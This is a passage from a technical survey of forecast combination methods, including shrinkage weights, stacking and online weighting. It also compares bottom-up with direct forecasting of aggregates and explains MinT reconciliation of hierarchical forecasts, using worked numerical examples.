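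A result by Jagannathan and Ma (2003), which Zou and colleagues recall, helps explain why banning negative weights works when the weights must also sum to one. The ban is equivalent to shrinking the estimated covariances that produce negative weights. If the errors of the two forecasts instead have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance is 4.5 and the optimal weights are 1.40 and −0.40. Banning negative weights changes these to 1 and 0. The unrestricted formula would give the same weights if the covariance were 4 and the variance of the worse forecast were 5.25 instead of 6.25. If the estimate of 4.5 was too high by chance, the constraint corrects it. If the estimate was right, the constraint raises the error variance from 3.80 to 4.00. With 20 past errors, the estimated weight of 1.40 has a standard error of about 0.39, so the forecaster can hardly tell whether the constraint is correcting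 an error or adding one.

Banning negative weights does reduce accuracy in mixed pools. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, estimated weights beat equal weights only when the optimal weights could be negative.

### Shrinking toward equal weights

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. With two forecasts and an estimated weight ŵ, a compromise is

w = ½ + θ(ŵ − ½)

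where θ = 0 gives equal weights and θ = 1 gives the estimated weight. A larger θ brings in more sampling noise, and a smaller one leaves more of the gap between one half and the best weight. Minimising the sum of the two costs, with the same approximation as before for the variance of ŵ, gives

θ = T / (T + T₀)

where T is the number of past errors and T₀ is the break-even sample, 16.6 in the example. The expected cost above the minimum error variance V* is then V*/(T + T₀). Estimated weights cost V*/T and equal weights cost V*/T₀, so the compromise is better than either at every sample size:

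| Past errors | Best θ | Equal weights | Estimated weight | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.49 |
| 17 | 0.51 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.46 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 3.56 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

The dispute is therefore over how far to move from equal weights toward estimated ones. At the break-even point, it is best to move about halfway. If the forecasts' standard deviations differ by only 5%, T₀ is 353, and with 40 past errors θ should be about 0.1, which is nearly equal weighting. T₀ depends on the true variances and correlation, so the forecaster has to guess θ or tune it on held-out data. A rough guess is usually good enough, because the error changes little near the best θ, just as it does near the best weight.

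The target doesn't have to be equality. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink toward weights s_i that reflect past accuracy, and they also use how far each current forecast μ_i lies from the average forecast μ̄. In the simplest version, the weights are non-negative, sum to one, and minimise

Σ w_i² (μ_i − μ̄)² + λ Σ (w_i − s_i)²

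Suppose three forecasters predict inflation of 2.0%, 2.2% and 3.6%, and their weights based on past records are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Those weights alone would give a combined forecast of 3.0%. With λ = 1, the weight on the outlying forecaster falls to 0.39 and the combined forecast falls to 2.69%. A larger λ gives the records more influence.

Su and colleagues tested the average of six such formulas on forecasts from the M5 competition, in which teams predicted Walmart's daily sales. They took 154 fairly aggregated series, learned the weights from 21 days of forecasts and tested them on the next seven. The error was 2.3% lower than that of the simple mean with the top five teams, and 4.7% lower with the top ten. Methods that used only one of the two sources of information gained little over the mean, with improvements of less than half a percent for inverse-error weights and 1% at most for averages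 that limit the influence of extreme forecasts.

The same test shows that estimated weights can perform badly when records are short. A regression that penalized large weights was 24% worse than the simple mean with five teams and 58% worse with ten. It had only 21 past errors per series, and its penalty pulled the weights toward zero, which is a poor target when the forecasts are good. The evidence for the regularized weights comes from a single test week, and from teams that the competition had ranked over a period including that week, so the pool contained few bad forecasts.

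### Learning from other series

A single product may have only 20 past forecast errors, but a retailer can learn weights from all its products at once. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), which Montero-Manso and colleagues published in 2020, learns a rule from many series that turns the features of each one into weights. These features include the strength of the series' trend and seasonality and how closely each value resembles the one before.

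To train the rule, the forecaster holds back the end of each series, runs every method on the rest, and records the error L_nm of method m on series n. A set of decision trees then maps the features x_n to one score per method, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Training makes

Σ_n Σ_m w_m(x_n) L_nm

as small as possible over all the series. A new series needs no record of past forecast errors. If it is strongly seasonal, it gets the weights that would have worked for other strongly seasonal series.

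Training minimizes the weighted average of the methods' errors, not the error of the weighted average forecast. The rule therefore learns which methods are accurate for which kinds of series, but doesn't account for whether their errors offset one another. It also relies on new series resembling the ones in the training set. Simulated series can enlarge a small training set, but the rule's accuracy then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

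### Updating after every outcome

Electricity companies and traders see outcomes every hour or minute, and can adjust the weights as they go. The standard method in machine learning multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks with the latest squared error, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

new w_i ∝ w_i × exp[−η (y − f_i)²]

This comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the data arise. Put outcomes and forecasts on a scale from 0 to 1, start with equal weights on m forecasts, and set η = ½. Then, over any number of periods,

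total squared error of the combination ≤ total squared error of the best single forecast + 2 ln m

The extra term is a bound on the regret, meaning the loss from not having known the best forecast in advance. The proof is short. On this scale exp[−½(y − f)²] is a concave function of f, so its value at the combined forecast is at least the weighted average of its values at the individual forecasts. That average is the factor by which the total weight, before rescaling, shrinks in the period. Multiplying over all periods gives

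exp(−½ × total for the combination) ≥ (1/m) × exp(−½ × total for the best forecast)

because the total weight started at m and can't end up smaller than the best forecast's share of it. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

For ten forecasts, the bound on regret is about 4.6. Averaged over the 8,760 hours of a year, this adds at most about 0.0005 to the MSE, the same as a constant error of about 2% of the series' range. Over 40 quarters it can add as much as 0.115, the same as an error of a third of the range every quarter, which is too large to be reassuring. Regret is also measured only against the best single forecast, which a plain average often beats, so a method can meet the guarantee and still lose to equal weights.

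Sudden shifts are also a problem, because a forecast with years of poor results has almost no weight left and needs a long time to regain it if conditions change in its favour. A common remedy is to give every forecast a small share of the total weight each period, which is again a form of shrinkage toward equal weights.

### Stacking on held-out forecasts

In stacking, the model that combines the forecasts has to be trained on forecasts for periods that were not used to fit the individual models. A very flexible model can fit its own training data almost perfectly, so weights based on that fit would favour whichever model overfitted most.

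Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, set aside five consecutive stretches of each series, each as long as the forecast horizon, just before the test period. They trained the base models on the data before the first stretch and forecast that stretch, then did the same for each of the next four. They trained the stacker on these forecasts and the actual outcomes.

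A linear stacker may use one weight per model everywhere, or separate weights for each series, horizon and quantile. For 11 models, 1,000 series, 24 horizons and nine quantiles, the number of weights ranges from 11 to almost 2.4 million. Greedy selection is simpler. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever model most reduces the held-out error, and it can add the same model more than once. If it adds one model six times in ten rounds, another three times and a third once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

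A multi-layer version also combines the stackers. Bosch and colleagues trained 14 stackers on the first four held-out stretches, used greedy selection on the fifth to learn how to combine them, and then retrained the stackers on all five.

The study compared 33 combination methods on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series and 110 million observations. The 11 base models ranged from a seasonal naive forecast and exponential smoothing to neural networks, boosted trees and one pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt. Without a second pretrained model, the study can't show how best to assign series among several. The table shows the best method of each type. Errors are relative to the median of the 11 forecasts, and times are what each method added for the probabilistic forecasts on a typical dataset.

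| Method | Probabilistic error | Datasets where best | Point error (MASE) | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 1.000 | 3 | 1.000 | 1 s |
| Picking the best model | 1.001 | 9 | 1.026 | 2 s |
| Weights from past performance | 0.963 | 3 | 0.989 | 2 s |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 4 | 0.975 | 11 s |
| Linear stacking | 0.947 | 3 | 0.975 | 11 s |
| Nonlinear stacking | 1.011 | 4 | 1.033 | 27 s |
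| Picking the best stacker | 0.973 | 1 | 0.967 | 484 s |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 20 | 0.954 | 721 s |

Learned weights clearly beat the median here. Weights based only on past performance achieved about two thirds of the gain in probabilistic accuracy and took two seconds. Multi-layer stacking was the most consistent method and came first on 20 datasets, but its average probabilistic error was only 0.2 percentage points lower than that of linear stacking, and it added about 65 times as much training time. Its advantage was larger in point forecasts, where it cut the error by 4.6%, compared with 2.5% for linear stacking.

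More flexibility didn't reliably help. Nonlinear stacking was worse than the median on average. It did very well on some datasets, and on those the top layer of the multi-layer version often gave it weight. But multi-layer stacking tended to do poorly on the 11 datasets where the stackers differed most in accuracy. Bosch and colleagues suspect that one held-out stretch was too little data to train the top layer. If so, the top layer has the same estimation problem as the stackers below it.

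The comparison is somewhat biased towards linear stacking over simple averages. Bosch and colleagues chose the representative of each type by its results on the test data, from 18 linear methods but only two simple averages. They also used only one random seed and one test period per dataset. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 5% gain across 50 datasets, but small differences between neighbouring rows of the table mean little.

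The results fit the estimation-error explanation of the forecast combination puzzle well, although they were presented as a challenge to the puzzle. The datasets averaged 1,800 series, so each model's weight could be estimated from thousands of past errors. Errors in different series at the same date are related, so the effective number is smaller, but it is still far larger than the 40 or so quarters in a typical macroeconomic study.

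### What combining costs

Computing the weights usually takes less computation than producing the held-out forecasts needed to estimate them. Bosch and colleagues had to train every base model five times to get held-out forecasts for five stretches. Skipping the final retraining of the stackers cut the added time of multi-layer stacking from 720 to 483 seconds and raised its relative error from 0.945 to 0.950.

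Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, measured accuracy and computing time on two large retail datasets, the M5 data and weekly sales from the VN1 competition. All the combinations were equal-weight averages, so the study is about how many models to include. Some averages used the most accurate models and others used the fastest:

| Forecast | M5 error | M5 computing hours | VN1 error | VN1 computing hours |
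|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.739 | 4.3 | 1.554 | 0.3 |
| Two most accurate | 0.741 | 16.6 | 1.478 | 0.6 |
| Three most accurate | 0.741 | 19.8 | 1.523 | 1.0 |
| Five most accurate | 0.748 | 30.6 | 1.550 | 8.0 |
| Five fastest | 0.750 | 21.1 | 3.664 | 1.0 |

On the VN1 data, averaging the two best models reduced the error by 5%, and adding more models lost most of that gain. The running time rose to eight hours because one of the models, a random forest, was slow. On the M5 data, XGBoost alone had a lower point error than any of the averages. Averaging more models slightly improved the M5 quantile forecasts, where the loss was 0.246 for XGBoost alone, 0.244 for an average of two models and 0.241 for an average of four.

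Zanotti concludes that two or three models are often enough. That holds for models picked for their accuracy, but they seem to have been ranked on the test year itself, whose results a forecaster could not have known. Averages of the fastest models generally kept improving up to five, mainly because each addition diluted the effect of some very poor models. On the VN1 data, even the average of five had more than twice the error of the best single model. Learning the weights could have shifted almost all of the weight to the good models, which equal weighting can't do.

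For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that the computing for an average combination costs about $2.25 million with frequent retraining, more than three times as much as for a typical single model. Not retraining at all during the year cuts the cost to about $500,000, and it raised point errors by less than 3%. Retraining less often is therefore a much better way to save money than using cruder weights, at least while demand patterns are stable, as they were in both datasets.

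### Where the two camps part

Both camps can accept all these results because they work with different data. Advocates of equal weights mostly study a few dozen past errors from forecasters of similar skill, while advocates of learned weights mostly study thousands of errors from models of very different quality. The break-even sample T₀ depends on both the number of past errors per weight and how much the members differ in quality.

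Experiments by Bosch and colleagues give some evidence on inequality among the base models. When they removed the five best models, which presumably left a more even pool, linear stacking's gain over the median fell from 5.3% to 2.2%, and that of performance-based weights fell from 3.7% to 0.6%. But multi-layer stacking kept its advantage of more than 5%, so inequality can't be the whole explanation.

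The formula for T₀ leaves out whether the ranking of the forecasts lasts. Suppose the best weight was 0.68 in the past, and only a fraction φ of its distance from one half carries over to the future. An estimated weight then aims at the wrong target, and the break-even sample becomes

T = T₀ / (2φ − 1)

With φ = 0.8, the example needs 28 past errors instead of 17, and with φ = 0.6 it needs 83. If half or less of the advantage carries over, equal weights do better however long the record is. The unstable predictors in Stock and Watson's study of output growth suggest a low φ. Rankings can be unstable in retail too. In the M5 test by Su and colleagues, choosing the team with the best recent record for each series gave errors 10% to 12% higher than the simple mean did.

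The most direct test would hold the pool and the test period fixed and vary only the length of the record. Bosch and colleagues came close when they reduced the number of held-out stretches from five to one. With two stretches, multi-layer stacking was already the best method and linear stacking was second. But each stretch covered every series in the dataset, so even their smallest sample was probably well beyond the break-even point. Picking the best model worked better with one stretch than with more, which suggests that older rankings were a poorer guide.

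A better design would take a large retail dataset and estimate weights from 10, 20, 40 and 80 past errors per series, first for each series separately and then pooled across 10, 100 and 1,000 series. It would do this once with models of similar accuracy and once with models of unequal accuracy, and measure how much of each model's advantage persisted into the test period. It would also test weights shrunk toward equality. If the estimation-error account is right, learned weights should overtake equal ones near T₀/(2φ − 1), and sooner when the models are unequal. If equal weights still forecast better with long records, unequal models and a stable ranking, the puzzle would need another explanation.

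## Adding up component forecasts or forecasting the total directly

The weights of a total's components are given, so the forecaster mainly has to choose whether to forecast the components. A bottom-up forecast is the sum of separate component forecasts, and a direct forecast comes from a model of the total. Direct models traditionally use only the total's past values, but they can also use past component data.

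According to *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components* (Cobb, 2017), institutions that publish short-term forecasts usually work bottom-up. One reason is that they have to explain their numbers. If a central bank forecasts 3% inflation, people will ask how much of it comes from energy, and a direct forecast has no breakdown. This is a good reason to forecast the components, but it doesn't affect which forecast of the total is more accurate.

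### The case for separate component models

Components often behave differently. Energy prices fluctuate sharply while rents rise slowly, so a forecaster can give each its own model and predictors. A single model of the total has to average over these differences.

The advantage of component data is that they show which part of the total has moved. Independent errors in the component forecasts partly cancel when added, but a direct forecast gets this benefit too, because the same shocks cancel inside the total.

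Suppose a total y has two components. The first, x, is an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9. The second, z, is white noise, meaning that its past says nothing about its future:

x_t = 0.9x_{t−1} + a_t and z_t = b_t

The shocks a and b are independent, each with a variance of 1. The best separate forecasts are 0.9 times the latest value for x and zero for z. The error of their sum is a + b, which has a variance of 2.00.

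To find the best forecast from the total's own past, subtract 0.9y_{t−1} from y_t:

y_t − 0.9y_{t−1} = a_t + b_t − 0.9b_{t−1}

The right-hand side has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.81 = 2.81. Its covariance with its own previous value is −0.9, because b_{t−1} appears in both, and its covariance with earlier values is zero. A series u_t − θu_{t−1}, where the u's are uncorrelated shocks with variance σ², has the same pattern if

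(1 + θ²)σ² = 2.81 and θσ² = 0.9

The total is therefore an ARMA(1,1), an autoregression with one lag and one lagged shock. Substituting θ = 0.9/σ² into the first equation gives

σ⁴ − 2.81σ² + 0.81 = 0

The roots are about 2.48 and 0.33. The forecaster can recover the shocks from past data only if θ is below one, and only the larger root gives such a θ (0.36). Since u is the one-step error of the direct forecast, that forecast's error variance is 2.48, or 24% more than with separate forecasts.

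When the total rises by 1, the forecast should rise by 0.9 if the increase came from x, and not at all if it came from z. A forecaster who sees only the total can't tell which it was and has to compromise. The best direct forecast gives the latest total a weight of 0.54, the one before it 0.19 and the one before that 0.07.

The gain disappears if z also has a coefficient of 0.9. Then

y_t − 0.9y_{t−1} = a_t + b_t

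and the total is itself an autoregression with a shock variance of 2.00. Any increase now fades at the same rate wherever it came from, so there is no need to know its source. The same calculation for other coefficients gives:

| Coefficient of the second component | Error variance, separate forecasts | Error variance, direct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
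| 0 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| −0.9 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, states the general rule that, with fixed weights and independent components, the gain is zero at every horizon only when all the components have the same dynamics. A gain of exactly zero is therefore very unlikely, but the table shows that the gain is tiny even when the components are only roughly similar.

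The gain also shrinks as the horizon lengthens. With white noise as the second component, the direct forecast's error variance is 24% higher one step ahead, 3.5% higher six steps ahead and less than 1% higher twelve steps ahead. This happens whenever the total returns to a fixed average, because all sensible forecasts eventually approach that average. Lütkepohl notes that the gain may last if the total drifts without returning.

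### The case for the direct forecast

These calculations all assume that the forecaster knows the right model for every component. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the models, and more components mean more parameters. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, count n(n + 1) parameters in a vector autoregression, a model in which each of n components depends on the previous values of all of them. With ten components the model has 110 parameters, while a one-lag autoregression of the total has two.

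Estimating this many parameters reduces accuracy less than their number suggests. With fixed weights, the forecast of the total depends on only n + 1 sums of those parameters, so estimation raises the error variance by a proportion of about (n + 1)/T, where T is the number of observations. With ten components and 100 observations, the increase is 11%, compared with 2% for the autoregression of the total. Before estimation error is counted, component data would have to reduce the error variance by about 8% to match the autoregression's accuracy.

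Fitting a separate autoregression to each component adds much less estimation error. Ten components require 20 parameters, but if the shocks are independent, the estimation errors also partly cancel in the sum. Estimation then raises the mean squared forecast error by a fraction of about 2/T, the same as for the direct forecast.

But separate models leave out links between components. Suppose monthly changes in energy prices are unpredictable, with a variance of 1, and transport prices change by half of last month's energy change plus their own shock, also with a variance of 1. Each series on its own is white noise, so separate models forecast no change in either, and the error variance of the sum is 2.25. The total is partly predictable from its own past because an energy shock affects it in two successive months. The best forecast from that past has an error variance of 2.13, so it beats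 the separate forecasts even when all parameters are known. A model that includes the link has an error variance of 2.00.

The bottom-up forecaster must therefore either accept the error from estimating the links or leave them out. The choice is easy with two components and one obvious link, but 50 components have 2,450 possible links, and the forecaster will leave out nearly all of them.

#### Common factors

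In *Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors*, Granger (1987) gives another argument for forecasting the total directly. A factor that has little effect on any single component can largely determine the total if it affects all the components. Pesaran and Chudik (2014), in *Aggregation in large dynamic panels*, credit Granger with first pointing out the role of common factors in aggregation.

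Suppose a total has 1,000 components, each with a variance of 1, of which 0.01 comes from a factor they all share and the rest is independent. The factor's contributions are perfectly correlated, so the variance of their sum is 1,000² × 0.01 = 10,000, while the variances of the independent parts add up to only 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The factor therefore accounts for 1% of each component's variance but 91% of the total's. Granger had larger numbers in mind and mentions the more than 80 million households in the United States at the time.

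Now suppose that a variable such as an interest rate reveals the factor one period ahead. Its correlation with any one component is 0.1. With 100 observations, the typical t-statistic is about 1, so a forecaster who models the components one by one will usually drop the variable as insignificant. If the forecaster drops it from every equation, the error variance of the bottom-up forecast is 10,990. A forecaster who models the total directly would almost certainly keep the variable, and the error variance would be close to 990.

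The loss comes from choosing predictors separately for each component. If every component equation keeps the same predictors, significant or not, the least-squares forecasts of the components add up exactly to the direct forecast of the total from those predictors. Granger's argument also depends on having many components. With five, the same factor accounts for only about 5% of the variance of the total, so the argument is much stronger for a retailer with thousands of products than for an index with five sub-indices.

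#### Errors in the same direction

Common factors also weaken the argument that component errors cancel. If an unexpected rise in oil prices pushes up energy, transport and food prices, the forecasts for all three are too low, so their errors add up instead of cancelling.

The direct forecast misses the oil shock too, so correlation alone doesn't make it the better choice, though positive correlation does narrow the gap. If the shocks in the example with x and white noise have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance is 3.00 for the separate forecasts and 3.25 for the direct one, a difference of 8% instead of 24%. When shocks tend to move in the same direction, a movement in the total is a better guide to what each component has done. With a correlation of −0.5, the variances are 1.00 and 1.69, a difference of 69%, because movements that offset each other in the total are visible only in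 the components.

Anyone comparing the two approaches on past data therefore has to account for these covariances. *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse, 1989) extended an older criterion by Grunfeld and Griliches to include them.

### Putting component data into the model of the total

Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, propose keeping a single equation for the total but adding past values of the components to it:

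y_t = κy_{t−1} + Σ(φ_i − κw_i)x_{i,t−1} + ν_t

In this condition, w_i is the weight of component i in the total, and φ_i is the effect of its previous value on the current total. If φ_i = κw_i for every component, with the same κ, the past total already contains all the useful information in the components' past values, so including them separately doesn't improve the forecast. In the first example, both weights are 1 and the effects are 0.9 and 0, so no single κ fits both components. When both effects are 0.9, κ = 0.9 fits both.

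With known parameters, adding component data can never make the forecast worse. Let v be the error of the best forecast that uses the data on the components as well as the total. Without the component data, the error is v + d, where d is the difference between the two forecasts. The forecaster who has all the data can calculate d in advance, and v is unpredictable from those data, so the two are uncorrelated. Hence

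Var(v + d) = Var(v) + Var(d)

In the example, 2.48 = 2.00 + 0.48. The two variances are equal only if the component data never change the forecast.

Hendry and Hubrich state in their abstract that this method should outperform both alternatives in population, that is, when the parameters are known. Their algebra supports a weaker claim about bottom-up forecasts. If the component forecasts use all the same information, their sum is identical to the direct forecast, so the new method can do better only when the component models omit some of that information. The method's practical advantage is that the forecaster doesn't have to model every component or forecast the weights.

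#### Why it can lose in practice

Estimation error can easily outweigh a small gain from using component data. When the second component in the table above has a coefficient of 0.8, a one-lag autoregression of the total has an error variance of about 2.018, compared with 2.00 for an equation with both components. That equation has one more parameter to estimate, so it needs roughly 110 observations to match the autoregression's accuracy. If the second component is white noise, the autoregression's error variance is 2.68, and the component data are worth including in practically any sample.

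Lütkepohl tested this by simulating five independent components, each a one-lag autoregression, with weights that varied slightly over time. He compared an autoregression of the total with models of the total that included one to five of the components, using 5,000 samples.

When all five components had a coefficient of 0.8, each added component made the forecasts worse. The losses were much smaller with 250 observations than with 100, as expected if estimation error was the cause. When the coefficients ranged from 0.3 to 0.95, component data improved one-step forecasts, and including two components worked best with 100 observations and one lag. With four lags, including more than one component made the forecasts worse than those of the autoregression.

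Component data helped most when the coefficients were 0.9, −0.9, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. In that case, even the largest models, with five components and four lags, beat the autoregression one step ahead, but there was little to gain six steps ahead. The simulations support including a few components that behave differently from the rest, although real components rarely have coefficients as far apart as 0.9 and −0.9.

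The relationships can also change after the forecaster has estimated them. Hendry and Hubrich list changes in the weights, in the correlations between components, in the components' effects on the total and in the total's own persistence. They argue that the first three favour a model without components. For example, if food and energy prices have always moved together, an equation that includes energy loses little accuracy by omitting food. A forecaster who selected variables on the earlier data could reasonably have left food out, but the omission reduces accuracy more once that correlation weakens.

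### When a component shifts

A sudden change in the level of a component hurts any forecast that doesn't anticipate it. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, find that such shifts at the forecast origin affect the methods' absolute accuracy but not their relative accuracy. The last observation comes from before the shift, so the shift leaves every forecast unchanged and adds the same amount to each forecast's error.

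Clements and Hendry show that the result doesn't hold if the shift happens one period earlier. The last observation then already includes it, and the methods react differently. Suppose that in the first example the level of one component rises permanently by 2, and the forecaster doesn't realise that this has happened. The mean squared errors of the next forecast are:

| Shift | Separate forecasts | Direct forecast |
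|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Either component, after the last observation | 6.00 | 6.48 |
| Persistent component, in the last observed period | 2.04 | 3.34 |
| White-noise component, in the last observed period | 6.00 | 3.34 |

After a shift at the forecast origin, the gap is still 0.48 but is a much smaller share of the error. With the earlier shift, the ranking depends on which component moved. The separate model for x carries most of an increase forward, which is nearly right. The model for z treats the increase as noise and forecasts a full return to the old level. The direct forecast carries about half of the increase forward in both cases. Clements and Hendry likewise conclude that neither method is better after such a shift unless one knows more about the process.

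Adding up component forecasts and forecasting the total directly give the same number if each forecast repeats the last observation, because the last values of the components add up to the last value of the total. This forecast adapts to a new level immediately, but it also carries forward all the noise in the last observation.

Forecasters can also test for a shift and correct their forecasts if they find one. Larson (2015), in *Forecasting an Aggregate in the Presence of Structural Breaks in the Disaggregates*, argues that this favours separate component models, because a shift in one component is easier to detect in that component's data than in the total. If n components have independent errors with the same variance, the noise in the total has a standard deviation √n times as large, so the test statistic for the shift is 1/√n as large.

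Suppose one of ten components shifts by four standard deviations of its own noise. The test statistic is about 4 for the component and 1.3 for the total. With normal errors, a test at the 5% level detects the shift about 98% of the time in the component, but only 24% in the total.

Testing ten series also produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm among the nine components that haven't shifted, and each one leads the forecaster to correct a forecast that was fine. In Larson's simulation of this case, the best significance level, judged by median bias, was about 0.05% for the components and 13% for the total. At 0.05%, a test on the component that shifted still detects the shift about 70% of the time, and false alarms are very rare.

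The advantage applies to shifts of moderate size, because both approaches miss very small shifts and detect very large ones. It also assumes that the components' errors are independent. If the errors tend to offset one another, the total is less noisy and shifts in it are easier to detect.

Larson applied the idea to proven oil reserves in the United States, the sum of reserves in 47 areas. Fracking and horizontal drilling had recently raised reserves in some areas but not in others. With corrections for detected shifts, the root mean squared error was 1.65% for the sum of the area forecasts, 1.79% for a model of the total with area data, and 2.16% for a model of the total alone. The study covers only a few years around one big change, and Larson chose the significance levels after seeing how well they worked, so the ranking of the first two methods could easily be luck.

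### Changing weights

Most of the theory treats the weights as fixed, but many weights change. As Lütkepohl points out, the European Union's unemployment rate weights each country by its labour force, and some measures of euro-area growth before 1999 use weights that depend on exchange rates. These weights are better treated as random variables, so a bottom-up forecaster has to forecast them too.

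Suppose two countries have equal weights of 0.5, and a forecaster predicts unemployment rates of 10% and 4%. The forecast for the total is 7.0%. If the first country's weight falls to 0.45, the true total is 6.7%, and the forecast is 0.3 percentage points too high even though both component forecasts were correct.

Changes in the weights of price indices usually matter less over a year. In the euro-area data used by Hendry and Hubrich, the weight of unprocessed food fell by almost 9% in one year, an unusually large change. If the weight started at 0.08 and food inflation was 3 points above inflation in everything else, that fall would lower total inflation by only about 0.02 points.

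Lütkepohl extends the theory to changing weights by modelling the total and the components together. One of these series is redundant when the weights are fixed, because it can be calculated from the others. If the weights change, the total also contains information about them, so the forecaster can include all the series.

With known parameters, the joint model is still at least as accurate as a model of the total alone, and the two are equally accurate only if past component values don't improve on a forecast from the total's own past. But changing weights can make component data useful when they would not be with fixed weights. If all the components have an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 and the weights are fixed, the total is an autoregression with the same coefficient, so component data don't improve the forecast. If the weights vary, the total no longer follows that simple model.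 In Lütkepohl's simulation of this case, the weights varied too little for the gain to offset the added estimation error.

How a change in weights affects the choice of method depends on whether the forecaster knows the new weights in advance. If so, the forecaster can apply them immediately when adding up component forecasts. In an equation for the total, the coefficients on the components reflect the old weights, so the forecaster has to adjust them by hand or wait for enough new data to re-estimate them.

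## Forecasting parts and total, then reconciling them

A forecaster can forecast both the components and the total, using whatever model suits each series, and then reconcile the forecasts, which means adjusting them until they add up. A central bank might use oil futures to forecast energy prices, existing leases for rents, and wage growth for total inflation. Before reconciliation, these base forecasts will almost never be coherent, meaning that the component forecasts won't sum exactly to the forecast total.

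*Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) traces reconciliation to 1942 work on national accounts by Stone, Champernowne and Meade. Unlike national accountants, who never learn the true values of the components they estimate, forecasters eventually do, so they can measure how accurate each forecast has been and adjust the less accurate ones more.

If the forecasts of the total and its parts were each the best possible from the same information, the part forecasts would add up to the total forecast, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A gap between the total forecast and the sum of the part forecasts therefore shows that the forecasts use different information or imperfect models, and its size is evidence about their errors.

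### From base forecasts to coherent ones

Suppose the base forecasts are 40 and 50 for two components and 100 for their total, which leaves a gap of 10. List the total first. The summing matrix S turns values of the components into values of all three series:

S = [1 1; 1 0; 0 1]

Semicolons separate the rows. The first row adds the components, and each of the other two copies one component. In a larger hierarchy, S has one row for each series and one column for each bottom-level series, which is a component the forecaster doesn't split further. The components can also be periods, such as the months of a year.

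The reconciliation matrix P turns the base forecasts, ŷ, into revised forecasts of the components, and S adds these up:

reconciled forecasts = S P ŷ

The result is coherent for any P. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) notes that bottom-up and top-down forecasts both have this form. Bottom-up uses P = [0 1 0; 0 0 1], which ignores the forecast of the total. Top-down splits the total in fixed shares and ignores the component forecasts. For example, P = [0.45 0 0; 0.55 0 0] gives components of 45 and 55.

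Most methods require PS = I, where I is the identity matrix, so that unbiased base forecasts remain unbiased after reconciliation. If the base forecasts are unbiased, their average is Sb, where b holds the expected values of the components. The revised component forecasts then average PSb, which equals b for every possible b only if PS = I. The condition also leaves forecasts unchanged if they already add up.

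Bottom-up forecasting meets this condition, but top-down forecasting doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues show that the condition is stricter than necessary, because top-down forecasts are also unbiased if the components' expected shares of the total never change.

### MinT

Many different matrices satisfy PS = I. Minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced in 2019, picks the one that gives the smallest sum of error variances over all the series. That sum is the trace of the reconciled forecasts' error covariance matrix. The solution is

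P = (S′Σ⁻¹S)⁻¹S′Σ⁻¹

Σ is again the error covariance matrix, now for the base forecasts of all the series. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to accurate forecasts and accounts for correlated errors. Multiplying by S′ adds up, for each component, the weighted forecasts of every series that includes it. The first factor, (S′Σ⁻¹S)⁻¹, rescales the result so that PS = I. It is also the error covariance matrix of the reconciled component forecasts.

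In the example, let the errors be uncorrelated, with a variance of 2 for the total and 4 for each component. Then

S′Σ⁻¹ = [0.5 0.25 0; 0.5 0 0.25]

S′Σ⁻¹S = [0.75 0.5; 0.5 0.75], with inverse [2.4 −1.6; −1.6 2.4]

P = [0.4 0.6 −0.4; 0.4 −0.4 0.6]

The first component becomes 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 44. The second becomes 0.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 54. The total is their sum, 98.

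When the errors are uncorrelated, a shortcut is to divide the gap in proportion to the error variances. The variances are 2 for the total and 4 for each of the two components, so the total falls by 2 and each component rises by 4.

Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves that shocks nobody could have foreseen drop out of the formula for P, because they affect the components and the total coherently. This answers the objection that uncorrelated errors are implausible because a surprise in one component is also a surprise in the total.

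Suppose each component also has an independent, unforeseeable shock with a variance of 3. The error variances are then 8 for the total and 7 for each component, and the total's error has a covariance of 3 with each component's. MinT still gives 44, 54 and 98, but it now reduces the total's error variance by only 5%, from 8 to 7.6, compared with 20%, from 2 to 1.6, without the shocks. Elliott and Liao's point about averaging economists' forecasts also applies here, because weights can reduce only the avoidable part of the error.

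### Simpler choices of Σ

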